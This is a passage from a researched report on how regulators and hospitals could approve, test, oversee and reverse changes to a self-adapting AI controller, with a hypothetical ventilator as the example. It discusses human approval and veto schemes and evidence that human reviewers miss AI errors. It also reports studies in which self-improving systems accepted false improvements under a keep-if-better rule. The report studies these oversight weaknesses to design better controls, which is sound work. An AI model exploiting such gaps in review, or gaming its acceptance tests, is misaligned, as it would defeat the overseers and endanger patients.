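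The proposal would also loosen the rules for devices that hospitals make for themselves. Hospitals can't currently transfer these devices to another legal entity, but the proposal would let them do so for reasons that include preparing for or responding to a public health emergency. One hospital could then perhaps retrain a model and share it with others, although it isn't clear that a retrained copy of a commercial controller would count as the hospital's own device. Freyer and colleagues worry that companies could use the exemption to reach patients without a conformity assessment of their own, and an emergency would give companies a good excuse to do this.

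### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers products such as industrial robots and cranes, applies from 20 January 2027. It comes closer than the other laws here to mentioning self-modification, with special rules for "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can assess many kinds of machine themselves, but a notified body has to take part in the assessment if a machine-learning component with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person approaches. Notified bodies are independent organisations that governments designate to assess products.

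The Regulation also sets design requirements for the control systems of such machines:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times in order to keep it safe.
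- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

A hypothetical robot that clears rubble after an earthquake would be allowed to learn a better grip on wet concrete, as long as the new grip created no hazard. It would not be allowed to teach itself to leave its work area, even to save a survivor's life. The requirements contain no emergency exception for the machine's own behaviour, so people would have to move it or use another machine. Once the EU has declared an emergency in its internal market, a 2024 amendment lets national authorities authorise some machines before a notified body has assessed them. Like Article 46, the amendment applies before machines reach users, not when they change in use.

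The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and the phrase has two plausible meanings. It might cover only systems that keep learning after they leave the factory. The drafting history supports this reading, because the Commission's 2021 proposal referred to AI systems in general and legislators replaced that with the narrower phrase. The requirement about a learning phase also fits a machine that changes in use. Alternatively, the phrase might cover any safety component whose behaviour came from machine learning, even if its model is now locked. The recitals justify outside assessment partly on the grounds that these components are opaque and depend on data, which is also true of a locked neural network.

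This dispute matters little for an emergency permission, since a system that retrains itself in use is self-evolving on either meaning. It could matter for the fallback, because if the machine switches to an older, locked neural network when someone stops the adaptation, the broader meaning would require an outside assessment of that network too. Manufacturers can avoid the question by submitting both networks for assessment, at some extra cost.

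The European Union's 2026 regulation also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act, including Articles 43 and 46, no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write the Act's main safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028. These include the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 43(4), so manufacturers will depend on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification. That definition also excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned, and it covers a change only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures.

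### Learning in flight

Aviation regulators are more restrictive than any of these. The FAA still treats learning in operation as a research topic, as the first section explained. EASA excludes it from its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which describes the evidence companies should prepare and covers only models that engineers train beforehand and freeze at approval. EASA released its first formal proposal for AI specifications for comment in November 2025. No civil aircraft is publicly known to have a certified flight-control system that keeps learning in flight.

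The main reason is how regulators approve aircraft. A type certificate covers a design, and each aircraft of that type has to match it. If a hundred aircraft each learned from their own flights, the airline would soon operate a hundred different designs. Engineers also demonstrate safety by tracing each requirement to tests of the finished software. If the software later changes, the aircraft is flying a version that those tests didn't cover. The research aircraft in the earlier section avoided both problems because NASA flew them as experiments, with test pilots and no passengers.

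Civil aircraft change their behaviour in emergencies only by switching between modes that engineers have already tested and certified. When sensors or computers fail on an Airbus with electronic flight controls, the system moves from its "normal law" to an "alternate" or "direct" law, with fewer automatic protections and more direct control for the pilot. Aircraft makers have had decades to imagine the failures that require these modes.

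A pilot's power to break operating rules in an emergency is not enough to allow the use of a learning controller, because the controller would have to be installed beforehand, and installing it would need approval.

The EU's AI Act applies to aviation only indirectly. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and a 2026 EU regulation extended that duty to more parts of aviation law. Neither law requires EASA to accept learning in flight.

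The regulators' reasons are weaker for a ventilator controller. Ten hospitals can share one version, so the number of designs stays small, and there are usually hours to test it, while in a damaged aircraft there may be only seconds. But the benefit of adaptation was also clearest in damaged aircraft, as the F-15 flights showed, so the present policy has a drawback that is unlikely to appear in any accident report.

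### Can a plan cover a change nobody foresaw?

Freyer and colleagues object that a plan approved in advance covers only the changes a company can anticipate when it applies, and with innovative AI it often can't anticipate them. This is the most serious objection to advance approval, and it is even stronger for emergencies, since a hospital wants an emergency permission largely because it cannot predict what will happen.

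The best reply is that the company has to foresee the adjustment, but not the event that makes it necessary. The X-15's designers, for example, only had to specify the gain and a rule for adjusting it. Likewise, a ventilator plan can describe patients by their measurements instead of a diagnosis. Doctors can measure the combination of low blood oxygen and elastic lungs even if they have no name for the disease. Some existing patients have this combination, including people with a blood clot in the lungs, so the provider could test the retraining on their records in advance and show the regulator the results. The FDA's own ventilator example already involves retraining for patients the company lacked data on.

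The reply works for some surprises and not for others. The invented controller, which for this purpose has approval only for adults, could meet any of the following:

| Surprise | Could a plan cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A disease lowers blood oxygen but leaves the lungs elastic | Yes | The provider can describe and rehearse the adjustment |
| The disease mainly affects children | No | They are outside the approved patient group |
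| The disease makes the oxygen sensor read too high | Not by retraining | The model would learn from false readings |
| Patients need more pressure than the hard bound allows | No | The bound is a protected part |
| Oxygen runs short and hospitals must ration it | No | The controller would need a different goal |

Self-modification would be a bad idea anyway in the cases that a plan can't cover. A controller that has never treated children should not train itself on them, and a model should not decide how to ration oxygen. Clinicians have to take over in these cases, and the provider can seek approval for a specific new version. A regulator can therefore approve in advance roughly the same changes that a careful hospital would allow.

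In some emergencies, an unplanned change to the model would work, and hospitals will have too few clinicians to manage without it. If a rule forbids the change, people will die in those cases who would otherwise have lived. But nobody can distinguish these emergencies at the time from those in which the change would make things worse.

Describing patients by measurements also has a weakness, because a wider description admits more cases that the provider never rehearsed and gives a regulator less reason to trust the rehearsals. Freyer and colleagues observe that the flexibility of US plans has depended in practice on what the regulator will accept. No published FDA example involves a disease that was unknown when the company applied, so a provider would have to ask the FDA whether it would accept a plan that covers one.

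The reference standard is another problem, as the FDA's ventilator example showed. Survival rates are the most convincing evidence, but they take weeks to collect. The plan needs a standard that is available in the first days of an unknown disease, such as the judgement of independent physicians combined with oxygen and pressure measurements. A regulator might reasonably object that physicians could all be wrong about a new disease, and allow the change only briefly, until outcomes are known.

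For the hypothetical ten hospitals, the core of such a plan might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the plan | Draft content |
|---|---|
| Description: patients | Ventilated adults with blood oxygen below 90% whose lungs take in at least 50 millilitres of air per centimetre of water pressure. A clinician confirms that each patient belongs to the group |
| Description: change | Retrain the small module, within the pressure caps in the change limits. Nothing else changes |
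| Description: installation | The controller retrains a copy automatically. A person installs it, at one hospital first |
| Description: frequency | At most once in 24 hours during a declared emergency, and never at other times |
| Protocol: reference standard | Two intensive-care physicians, neither employed by the provider, judge each test setting separately. A third decides if they disagree |
| Protocol: failure | If the new version misses any pass mark, or the physicians cannot complete their review, nobody installs it and clinicians take over |
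| Impact assessment | Expected effects on patients with the new disease, ordinary patients and patients with asthma, and the risk of lung injuries that appear only after several days |

The frequency row makes the emergency declaration part of the device's approval. If the hospitals let a declaration lapse and the controller then installed another version, the provider would breach its plan as well as the hospitals' rules. The failure row covers the case where the FDA's hypothetical company had to change its standard. If too few physicians are free to judge the settings, the provider can lawfully follow its plan, whereas a company that improvised a new standard would need a new application.

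A provider that also sells in the EU could put the same text into its technical documentation to use the exception in Article 43(4) of the AI Act. It would have to do so before its first conformity assessment under the Act, because the exception covers only changes the provider had determined by then.

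## Testing a change in hours or minutes

An acceptance test determines whether a changed model may replace the current one. The FDA expects a provider to set the pass marks in its modification protocol before it changes anything, but the provider still needs enough cases to test the model on. Early in an outbreak, both those cases and the physicians who can judge them are scarce. The hypothetical ventilator controller retrains in an hour, but testing the new version takes much longer.

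### The order of the tests

Engineers first freeze the new version so that it doesn't change during the test and the results still apply to it. The hospitals then run it on cases they set aside before the retraining, so that the controller could not learn from them. All the settings for one patient must go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the controller could score well on patients it had already learned from. Sunaryono (2026) warns in *BRIDGE*, a study of rules for accepting model updates, that such leakage makes test scores too optimistic, and cites a review that found leakage of various kinds in 294 machine-learning papers.

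The controller can't learn from cases held back for testing. At the height of the invented outbreak, the ten hospitals produce about 714 settings a day. If they hold back 200, the controller has about 514 left, including about 41 unsafe ones it needs to learn to avoid.

Two physicians judge each setting, as the draft plan requires. They should also judge the old version's settings for the same cases, without knowing which version produced each setting. Gong and colleagues recommend comparing successive versions with one fixed evaluator under the same conditions, since a lower failure count could otherwise come from a more lenient judge.

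The next test uses old cases: ordinary patients, patients with asthma, and every failure that the hospitals have confirmed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues define a safe update without reference to how well the model does on its new task. By that definition, a version fails if it helps patients with the new disease but mishandles asthma. This test can take minutes because physicians can agree on a safe range of settings for each stored case long before an emergency, and software can then check the new version against those ranges.

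The hospitals then run the new version in shadow mode while the old version or the clinicians control the ventilators. This can expose problems that don't appear in stored cases, such as a sensor that drops out.

Shadow running can also reduce the physicians' work. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) points out that when two models give the same answer, they are equally right or wrong, so only the cases where they differ can show which is better. Across tests on 785 pairs of old and new models, experts had to judge a median of 327 cases when they looked only at disagreements, compared with 2,906 when they judged random cases. Sometimes experts don't need to judge any cases, because the rate of disagreement already limits how much worse the new model can be. For example, if the two ventilator versions differ on at most 1% of ordinary patients' settings, the new version's unsafe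 rate for those patients can be at most one percentage point higher.

The method is less useful for the new disease. Comparing the two versions' disagreements doesn't reveal the settings that both get wrong, and the unchanged controller gets many wrong. Balachandran's proof also covers predictions, which don't alter the thing they predict, but a ventilator setting alters the patient. In shadow mode, the new version never treats the patient, so physicians can judge its next setting but can't see what a whole day of its settings would do. Only real use can show that, so the last stage of the test is a release at one hospital.

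### How many cases a test needs

A version that makes no unsafe settings in *n* test cases may still have an unsafe rate *p* above zero. The chance of *n* clean cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this bound is close to 3/*n*. A hundred clean cases therefore rule out rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean cases. If one case fails, the number needed rises to about 4,700.

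All ten hospitals together would need more than four days to produce 3,000 settings, but the declaration lasts only 72 hours. At a minute per setting, each of the two physicians would also spend 50 hours judging them. Software can check 3,000 old cases in minutes. The hospitals can therefore rule out fairly rare failures in ordinary patients but not in patients with the new disease, who must rely on the fixed air-pressure limit for protection against rare lethal settings.

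A more realistic aim is to show that the new version beats the unchanged controller, which makes 8 unsafe settings in 100. The testers choose a maximum number of failures low enough that a version with the same 8% rate would pass at most 5% of the time. The maximum is 3 for 100 cases and 9 for 200.

| True unsafe rate of the new version (invented) | Chance of passing, 100 cases | Chance of passing, 200 cases |
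|---|---|---|
| 3% (good change) | 65% | 92% |
| 5% (same as clinicians) | 26% | 45% |
| 8% (no better than the unchanged controller) | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 20% (bad change) | Below one in a million | Below one in a million |

Even the smaller test almost never passes a bad change, provided the test cases resemble the real patients. However, it rejects a good change about one time in three. The second hundred cases take each physician another 100 minutes. If the unchanged controller is still running during that delay, it will produce two or three more unsafe settings across the group than a good change would have. Wrongly rejecting a good change leads to about 36 more unsafe settings a day, so the larger test is worth the wait.

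Where clinicians could take over, the new version should have to beat their unsafe rate of 5%, not just the unchanged controller's 8%. A version that only equals the clinicians passes the larger test against the controller 45% of the time. The comparison with 8% makes sense only at a hospital with too few clinicians to run the ventilators. For a good change to pass the test against 5% four times in five, the hospitals would need about 650 cases, which would take each physician nearly 11 hours to judge.

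These figures treat the cases as independent, but ten settings for one patient provide less information than one setting for each of ten patients. If the 200 settings came from only 20 patients, and results from the same patient had a correlation of just 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 105 independent cases. The sample also provides little information about small groups. About 20 of the 200 settings would be for patients with asthma, and even if all 20 were safe, the upper bound for that group would be 14%. The hospitals could hold back more of these patients' cases.

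### Repeated attempts

If a version fails, engineers will adjust it and try again. A version no better than the old one has a 3.7% chance of passing each time. Over ten such attempts with fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.037)¹⁰, or about 31%. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) give the general formula in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* and point out that the chance approaches 100% as attempts continue.

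They solve the problem by dividing one allowance for error among all future attempts. Each attempt's share shrinks with the square of its number, so the first gets about 61% of the allowance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The shares never total more than the allowance, however many attempts follow. With a 5% allowance and 200 fresh cases for each attempt, the first ventilator version could fail at most 8 cases and still pass, and the second at most 6. A good change would pass 85% of the time on the first attempt but only 61% on the second. This would give engineers a reason to wait to submit a version until they expect it to pass.

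Sun and colleagues tried their method on two AI programs that analyse data. One decides whether two versions of a drug deliver the same dose to the body, and the other decides whether a company should launch a product feature. A language model proposed ten successive updates to each program. The programs were meant to declare a nonexistent equivalence or improvement at most 5% of the time. Without checks, this false-positive rate reached 9.8% for the drug program and 18.3% for the product program. With their method, which tests each frozen version on newly simulated data, the rate stayed at or below 4.5% in the simulated conditions but reached 5.8% in a few conditions outside them. The guarantee covers only what the testers can simulate, and in the first week of an outbreak nobody can simulate the new disease reliably.

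Because fresh cases take time to collect, the hospitals will want to reuse the same 200. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer testing 50 changes, none of which could improve the model, on the same 100 cases. An ordinary test, repeated for each change, approved at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations. The paper measured performance by how well the model ranked positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the end, the test indicated a gain of at least 0.02, while true performance had dropped by 0.025 on average. This can happen even if the developer never looks at the cases, because knowing which changes passed is enough to steer later ones towards the peculiarities of the sample.

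Their remedy is to tell the developer only whether each version passed and to tighten the threshold to allow for the earlier tests. Simple tightening also blocks many good updates. In a second simulation, with 15 tests of mostly useful updates, an average of two updates passed under the simplest correction and 5.5 under the best of their methods. That method does better partly because the developer writes down the retraining procedure in advance, which a provider with a PCCP has largely done already. The method also performed best on real intensive-care records, where the model had to predict a dangerous fall in blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

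Many self-improving systems use a much weaker rule and keep any change that raises their score. Sunaryono found that between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates this rule accepted brought no improvement on new data. For gains of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%, and for gains above two points it was at most 4%. Sunaryono's alternative uses separate cases to choose an update and to judge it, and accepts the update only if a cautious estimate of the gain exceeds a set margin. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. In 12 tasks based on past clinical data, the share fell from 20% to zero. But the method typically used 1,800 labelled cases for each decision, far more than the hospitals would have in the first days. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents that reuse their benchmarks, and reports that stricter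 testing reduced false promotions from as many as 20.7% to none.

A sequential test suits an emergency better, because staff can check the results after every case and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test in *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) works like a series of bets.

The test compares the old and new versions on the same cases and ignores those where both are right or both are wrong. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes half of the current total on the new version in each remaining case. The total is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version is right and halved if it is wrong. If the new version is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so reaching 20 counts as a pass.

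Eight wins in a row would be enough for the sequential test to accept a change. A good ventilator change corrects about 5 settings in every 100, so reaching eight wins would take about 160 cases, even with no losses. That is not many fewer than the 200 in a fixed test, but staff would not have to choose the number in advance. In a controlled experiment with small language models that edited their own instructions, ZayxShawn found that 30% to 42% of the changes accepted by the keep-if-better rule were false improvements, while the sequential test accepted none. The 5% limit applies to each version separately, so the hospitals would still have to divide their allowance among repeated attempts.

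### Bio-creep

Repeated updates also risk "bio-creep", the gradual decline described earlier. Feng and colleagues compared several approval policies in two 2019 simulations, and the table shows the sensitivity of the final model under each policy. In one simulation the proposed versions got steadily worse, and in the other they improved for a while and then alternately worsened and recovered.

| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, improvement then ups and downs |
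|---|---|---|
| Never change the model | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with all approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Only the policy with an error budget did well in both simulations. The budget limits the expected number of bad approvals over the latest 15 rounds. Each test uses some of it, and the policy gets that amount back once the test is more than 15 rounds old. In a variant of this policy, a provider earns extra budget when a version proves clearly better, so a provider with a good record can move faster.

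The protection slows approvals. When every proposal was a large improvement, the budgeted policy ended with almost the same sensitivity as a policy that approved everything, about 80%. But its average sensitivity over the whole period was 75%, compared with 79% for the policy that approved everything, because patients waited longer for each improvement.

Shifting conditions, the weakness noted earlier, caused more harm. The budgeted policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original model would have reached 77% if left unchanged. The cases held back for testing in an outbreak should therefore be recent.

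The draft limits allow at most six changes under a declaration and one renewal, so little bio-creep can occur within one emergency. The greater risk is that the hospitals keep the last changed version and use it as the standard in the next emergency. Testers should therefore keep the originally approved version and every later approved one available for comparison.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) presents a method for approving updates while conditions shift. The method keeps a range of approval rules, from cautious to permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. It can also abstain from making a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. As long as conditions change no faster than an assumed limit, the average loss stays within a small margin of that fixed loss. For the ventilators, abstaining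 would mean handing over to clinicians, so the fixed loss would be the clinicians' 5% unsafe rate.

The proof doesn't extend to the ventilator controller. Feng assumes that staff can learn the right answer for every case they sample, and excludes software that predicts the effect of treatment, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared under a different treatment. The 2019 simulations also leave out devices that treat patients. Both studies are good evidence about how repeated approvals go wrong, but neither shows that an error budget would keep a ventilator safe.

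### Outcomes that come late or not at all

Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test meant to detect cancer early. The right answer is a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months, but doctors may disagree, some patients never get a clear answer, and the test result may influence what the doctor does next.

Testing the ventilator controller presents the same difficulties over a shorter period. When a clinician corrects an unsafe setting, nobody finds out whether that setting would have caused an injury. Because the draft plan relies on the physicians' early judgement, a pass should be provisional. The hospitals can score the same cases again after five days, when more of the lung injuries have appeared, and withdraw the version if it no longer meets the pass mark.

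The test also needs a rule for missing judgements, and the group should write it before anyone knows the results. Leaving out unjudged cases makes a version look better than it is if the physicians skipped the hardest patients. Counting them as unsafe is safer but demanding, because if the physicians leave 10 of the 200 cases unjudged, the version fails no matter how well it did on the other 190. The draft plan already sends disagreements to a third physician, which should keep the number of missing judgements small. If staff are still too busy to finish the review, they are probably also too busy to monitor a new version.

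### CrowdStrike's fast channel

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an urgent update that crashed computers around the world. Its Falcon software watches Windows computers for attacks, and the company updated it through two channels. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went through extensive tests and then a staged release, first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The urgent update went through the other channel, Rapid Response Content, which let the company react quickly to new threats. This channel carried configuration data, not program code or AI models, and the company sent it out after an automatic check, without a staged release.

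CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the fault had existed since February. The definition of a new type of detection rule had 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. During development, the test cases accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The first four rules, released in March and April, also accepted any value and worked. On 19 July the company released a rule that checked the 21st input. The validator passed it because the validator also expected 21 inputs. When the program tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

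CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crippled millions of Windows devices (The Hacker News, 2024). Getting about 99% of the Windows sensors back online took ten days, until 29 July. The quick withdrawal protected computers that had not yet received the file but did not repair those that had already crashed.

The company had relied on the March stress test, the validator and the success of the four earlier rules. Four successes are very weak evidence, since by the exact calculation behind the 3/*n* rule they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. None of the four rules had used the faulty input either. The validator could not catch the error because it was built on the same wrong assumption. A ventilator provider could make the same mistake by checking a new version only in its own test program. It should also test the version on the hospitals' actual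 equipment, including with missing and extreme readings.

After the crash, CrowdStrike made the program check the number of inputs before reading them and began testing every new rule individually. It now releases new rules to a small group first and then to increasingly larger ones, waiting after each step, and can reverse a release if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install the updates. The company also hired two outside firms to review the code. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the new test procedures and extra release stages as completed.

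Staging would probably have prevented most of the damage, because the crashes came so quickly that a short wait after the first group would have revealed them. Speed mattered because attackers also move fast, but an hour's delay would have done far less harm than the crash did.

### One hospital first

A bad version of the ventilator controller would take longer to notice than a crashed computer. Suppose that one hospital uses the new version for 24 hours, or about 71 settings, and withdraws it at the sixth unsafe setting. The hospital would withdraw a bad version 99.8% of the time, after about ten hours on average, and a good version about 2% of the time. A version no better than the unchanged controller would pass about half the time, so the single-hospital stage can't replace the test on 200 held-back cases.

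The first hospital may also have few patients with asthma, or newer ventilators than the others. Extending the release to two or three different hospitals before the rest, as CrowdStrike now does with its groups, would reveal some of these problems but would take another day.

None of this can be done in minutes. In one hour the ten hospitals produce about 30 settings. Even if all 30 were safe, the upper bound on the unsafe rate would be about 10%, so the new version could still be as bad as the old one. In that time the hospitals can check the old cases, the change limits and whether the software runs, but not whether the change helps patients with the new disease. If a decision can't wait longer than an hour, the hospitals should hand it over to clinicians or switch to a mode that the provider tested before the emergency.

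## Approving, watching and reversing a change

After a changed model passes its acceptance test, a person or the system must still decide whether to install it. A person can approve each change first, the system can announce a change and install it unless someone vetoes it in time, or the system can install the change immediately and have it reviewed later. The choice matters most when nobody responds, because the change is then installed under the second and third options but not the first.

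| Arrangement | What it suits | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval first | Changes that could injure people before staff noticed, where waiting does little harm | The change stays out |
| Veto within a set time | Frequent small changes that staff can easily undo | The change goes in unread |
| Adoption first, review afterwards | Narrow adjustments within seconds, and changes that only make the system more cautious | The change stays in until somebody looks |

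The X-15's controller could only have worked by adopting its changes before anyone reviewed them. A ventilator allows more time for review. Suppose a new version of the invented controller passes its test at midnight, and nobody reads the request until noon. The first hospital makes about 36 settings in those 12 hours. If clinicians make them, 0.7 more will be unsafe than if a good new version had made them. Under a veto rule, a bad version would have gone into use during that time and made about five more unsafe settings than the clinicians.

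Treating silence as consent does less harm than requiring approval if the chance of a bad version is below the 12% break-even point calculated earlier, and a version that has passed its test should be well below that. But the test is reliable only if its cases resemble the hospital's patients, and the physician on duty is the person most likely to notice that they don't. If the physician doesn't read the veto request, the change goes ahead without that check, and it prevents less than one unsafe setting a night. The hospitals should therefore require approval before a change takes effect, as nuclear plants do for departures from the licence, which a senior operator must authorise.

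Where a veto makes sense, the time limit for using it should start when a named person opens the request, so that a lost message delays the change instead of letting it go ahead.

A broken connection is more dangerous after installation, because it can block an order to withdraw the new version. The design by Malomgré and Simoens limits how long a withdrawal may take to reach every copy, but no order can reach a hospital while it is offline. Each approval should therefore expire after a set time. The controller would warn staff before the approval expired and, unless someone on site renewed it, hand over to clinicians. Staff should also be able to stop the controller at any time without asking anyone.

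### How often people catch a machine's errors

Approval protects patients only if the approver notices what is wrong. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested something close to this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025). They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The physicians then saw an AI's recommended doses and said whether they would stop a machine from giving them automatically.

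The researchers had made 76 of the 228 recommendations unsafe. Physicians stopped 83% of these, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. The conditions favoured the physicians, who had no time pressure and had already chosen their own doses. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the physicians look better at catching errors than they are. Eye-tracking showed that the physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the AI's explanations or the patient's chart and monitor when a recommendation was unsafe.

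Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) added time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, a participant who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. The rate was the same with and without the countdown. It would be higher if it covered only the cases where the AI was wrong, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right.

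When participants did follow the AI to a wrong answer, they were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. Each average comes from only 19 widely varying cases, so the difference could be due to chance. People also relied more on the AI when they were short of time, and the evidence for this is firmer. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it). Even with the countdown running, the AI helped overall, cutting the average error from 15.3 points to 12.2.

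Training may help people resist bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. The public switched from their own answer to incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%, though the groups differ in more than training. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias (accepting a machine's output too readily) in nine studies but not four others. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs.

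Errors that leave no visible trace are harder to catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on three live experiments and caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. Those shares may be low partly because other agents caught errors first. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

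No one in these studies was asked to approve a changed model. An approver judges a summary of how a new version behaves across many patients, which is probably harder than judging one dose at one bedside. The 83% from the simulated ward is therefore probably optimistic for an approver during an outbreak.

### What the approver should see

The approver should judge a few cases before seeing the new version's settings, since people drift towards a machine's answer once they have seen it. The coding experiment suggests showing specific failures as well as an overall score. Rejecting the change should take no more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

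For the hypothetical ventilator controller, the approver might receive one page like this. All the figures are invented.

| Item | What the page shows |
|---|---|
| Cases to judge first | Ten recent patients. The approver enters a setting for each before seeing the new version's |
| Test result | 5 of 200 settings unsafe, with up to 8 allowed. The true rate could be about 5% |
| Patients with asthma | 1 of 20 settings unsafe. The true rate could be 22% |
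| Largest difference from the current version | Air pressure higher by 1.9 centimetres of water, with that patient's record |
| Not tested | Lung injuries that take more than a day to appear |
| Alternative | Clinicians are available for 60 of the next day's 71 settings |
| Reversal | Who takes over, how to stop the version, and the date of the last drill |

Based on this page, the approver could let the new version treat patients without asthma and leave those with asthma to clinicians, instead of approving or rejecting it outright. The overall result is good, but the test provides little evidence about asthma, and the hospital has clinicians for most of its settings.

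### The San Francisco power cut

Human confirmation also requires enough people to give it. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis, and many traffic lights went dark. Many of the taxis needed an answer from a person at about the same time, although they were not changing their own software.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the reply. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests came close together and formed a backlog.

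Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total doesn't show how many stops came from waiting for a reply, since Waymo cautions that some had other causes, such as congestion.

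City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the city's emergency department called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

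Waymo said it had set its confirmation rules during early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. That may be enough when requests come at different times for unrelated reasons, but a power cut makes them arrive together.

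An outbreak would do the same to the ten invented hospitals. Suppose the controller sends any unusual setting to a physician to confirm. In normal times, 3 of the group's 30 settings an hour might be unusual, but with a new disease all 30 could be. A physician who spends three minutes on each can answer 20 an hour. After six hours, 60 requests are waiting, and each new one waits three hours for review.

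A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much of its work people will have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo director told the hearing that it can now send an instruction to the whole fleet, so that cars needn't contact a remote worker at each dark light, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One decision can then replace thousands, though a mistake in it would affect every car. The cars also needed coordinating because some were blocking others, as Stanford CIS noted. Clearing a street could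 therefore mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers deal with each one separately.

A prompt human reply can also be wrong, and can turn a system's correct decision into a dangerous one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and prompted a remote worker to confirm whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

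When the cars got no reply during the power cut, they waited, which is cautious on an empty street but a bad default in front of an ambulance. For each kind of request, the hospitals need a default that stays safe if nobody answers for several hours. It is safe to leave an untested version out of service that long, but not to leave a patient on an old setting until a physician replies, so an unanswered request about a patient should go to a clinician at the bedside.

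### A monitor that can take over

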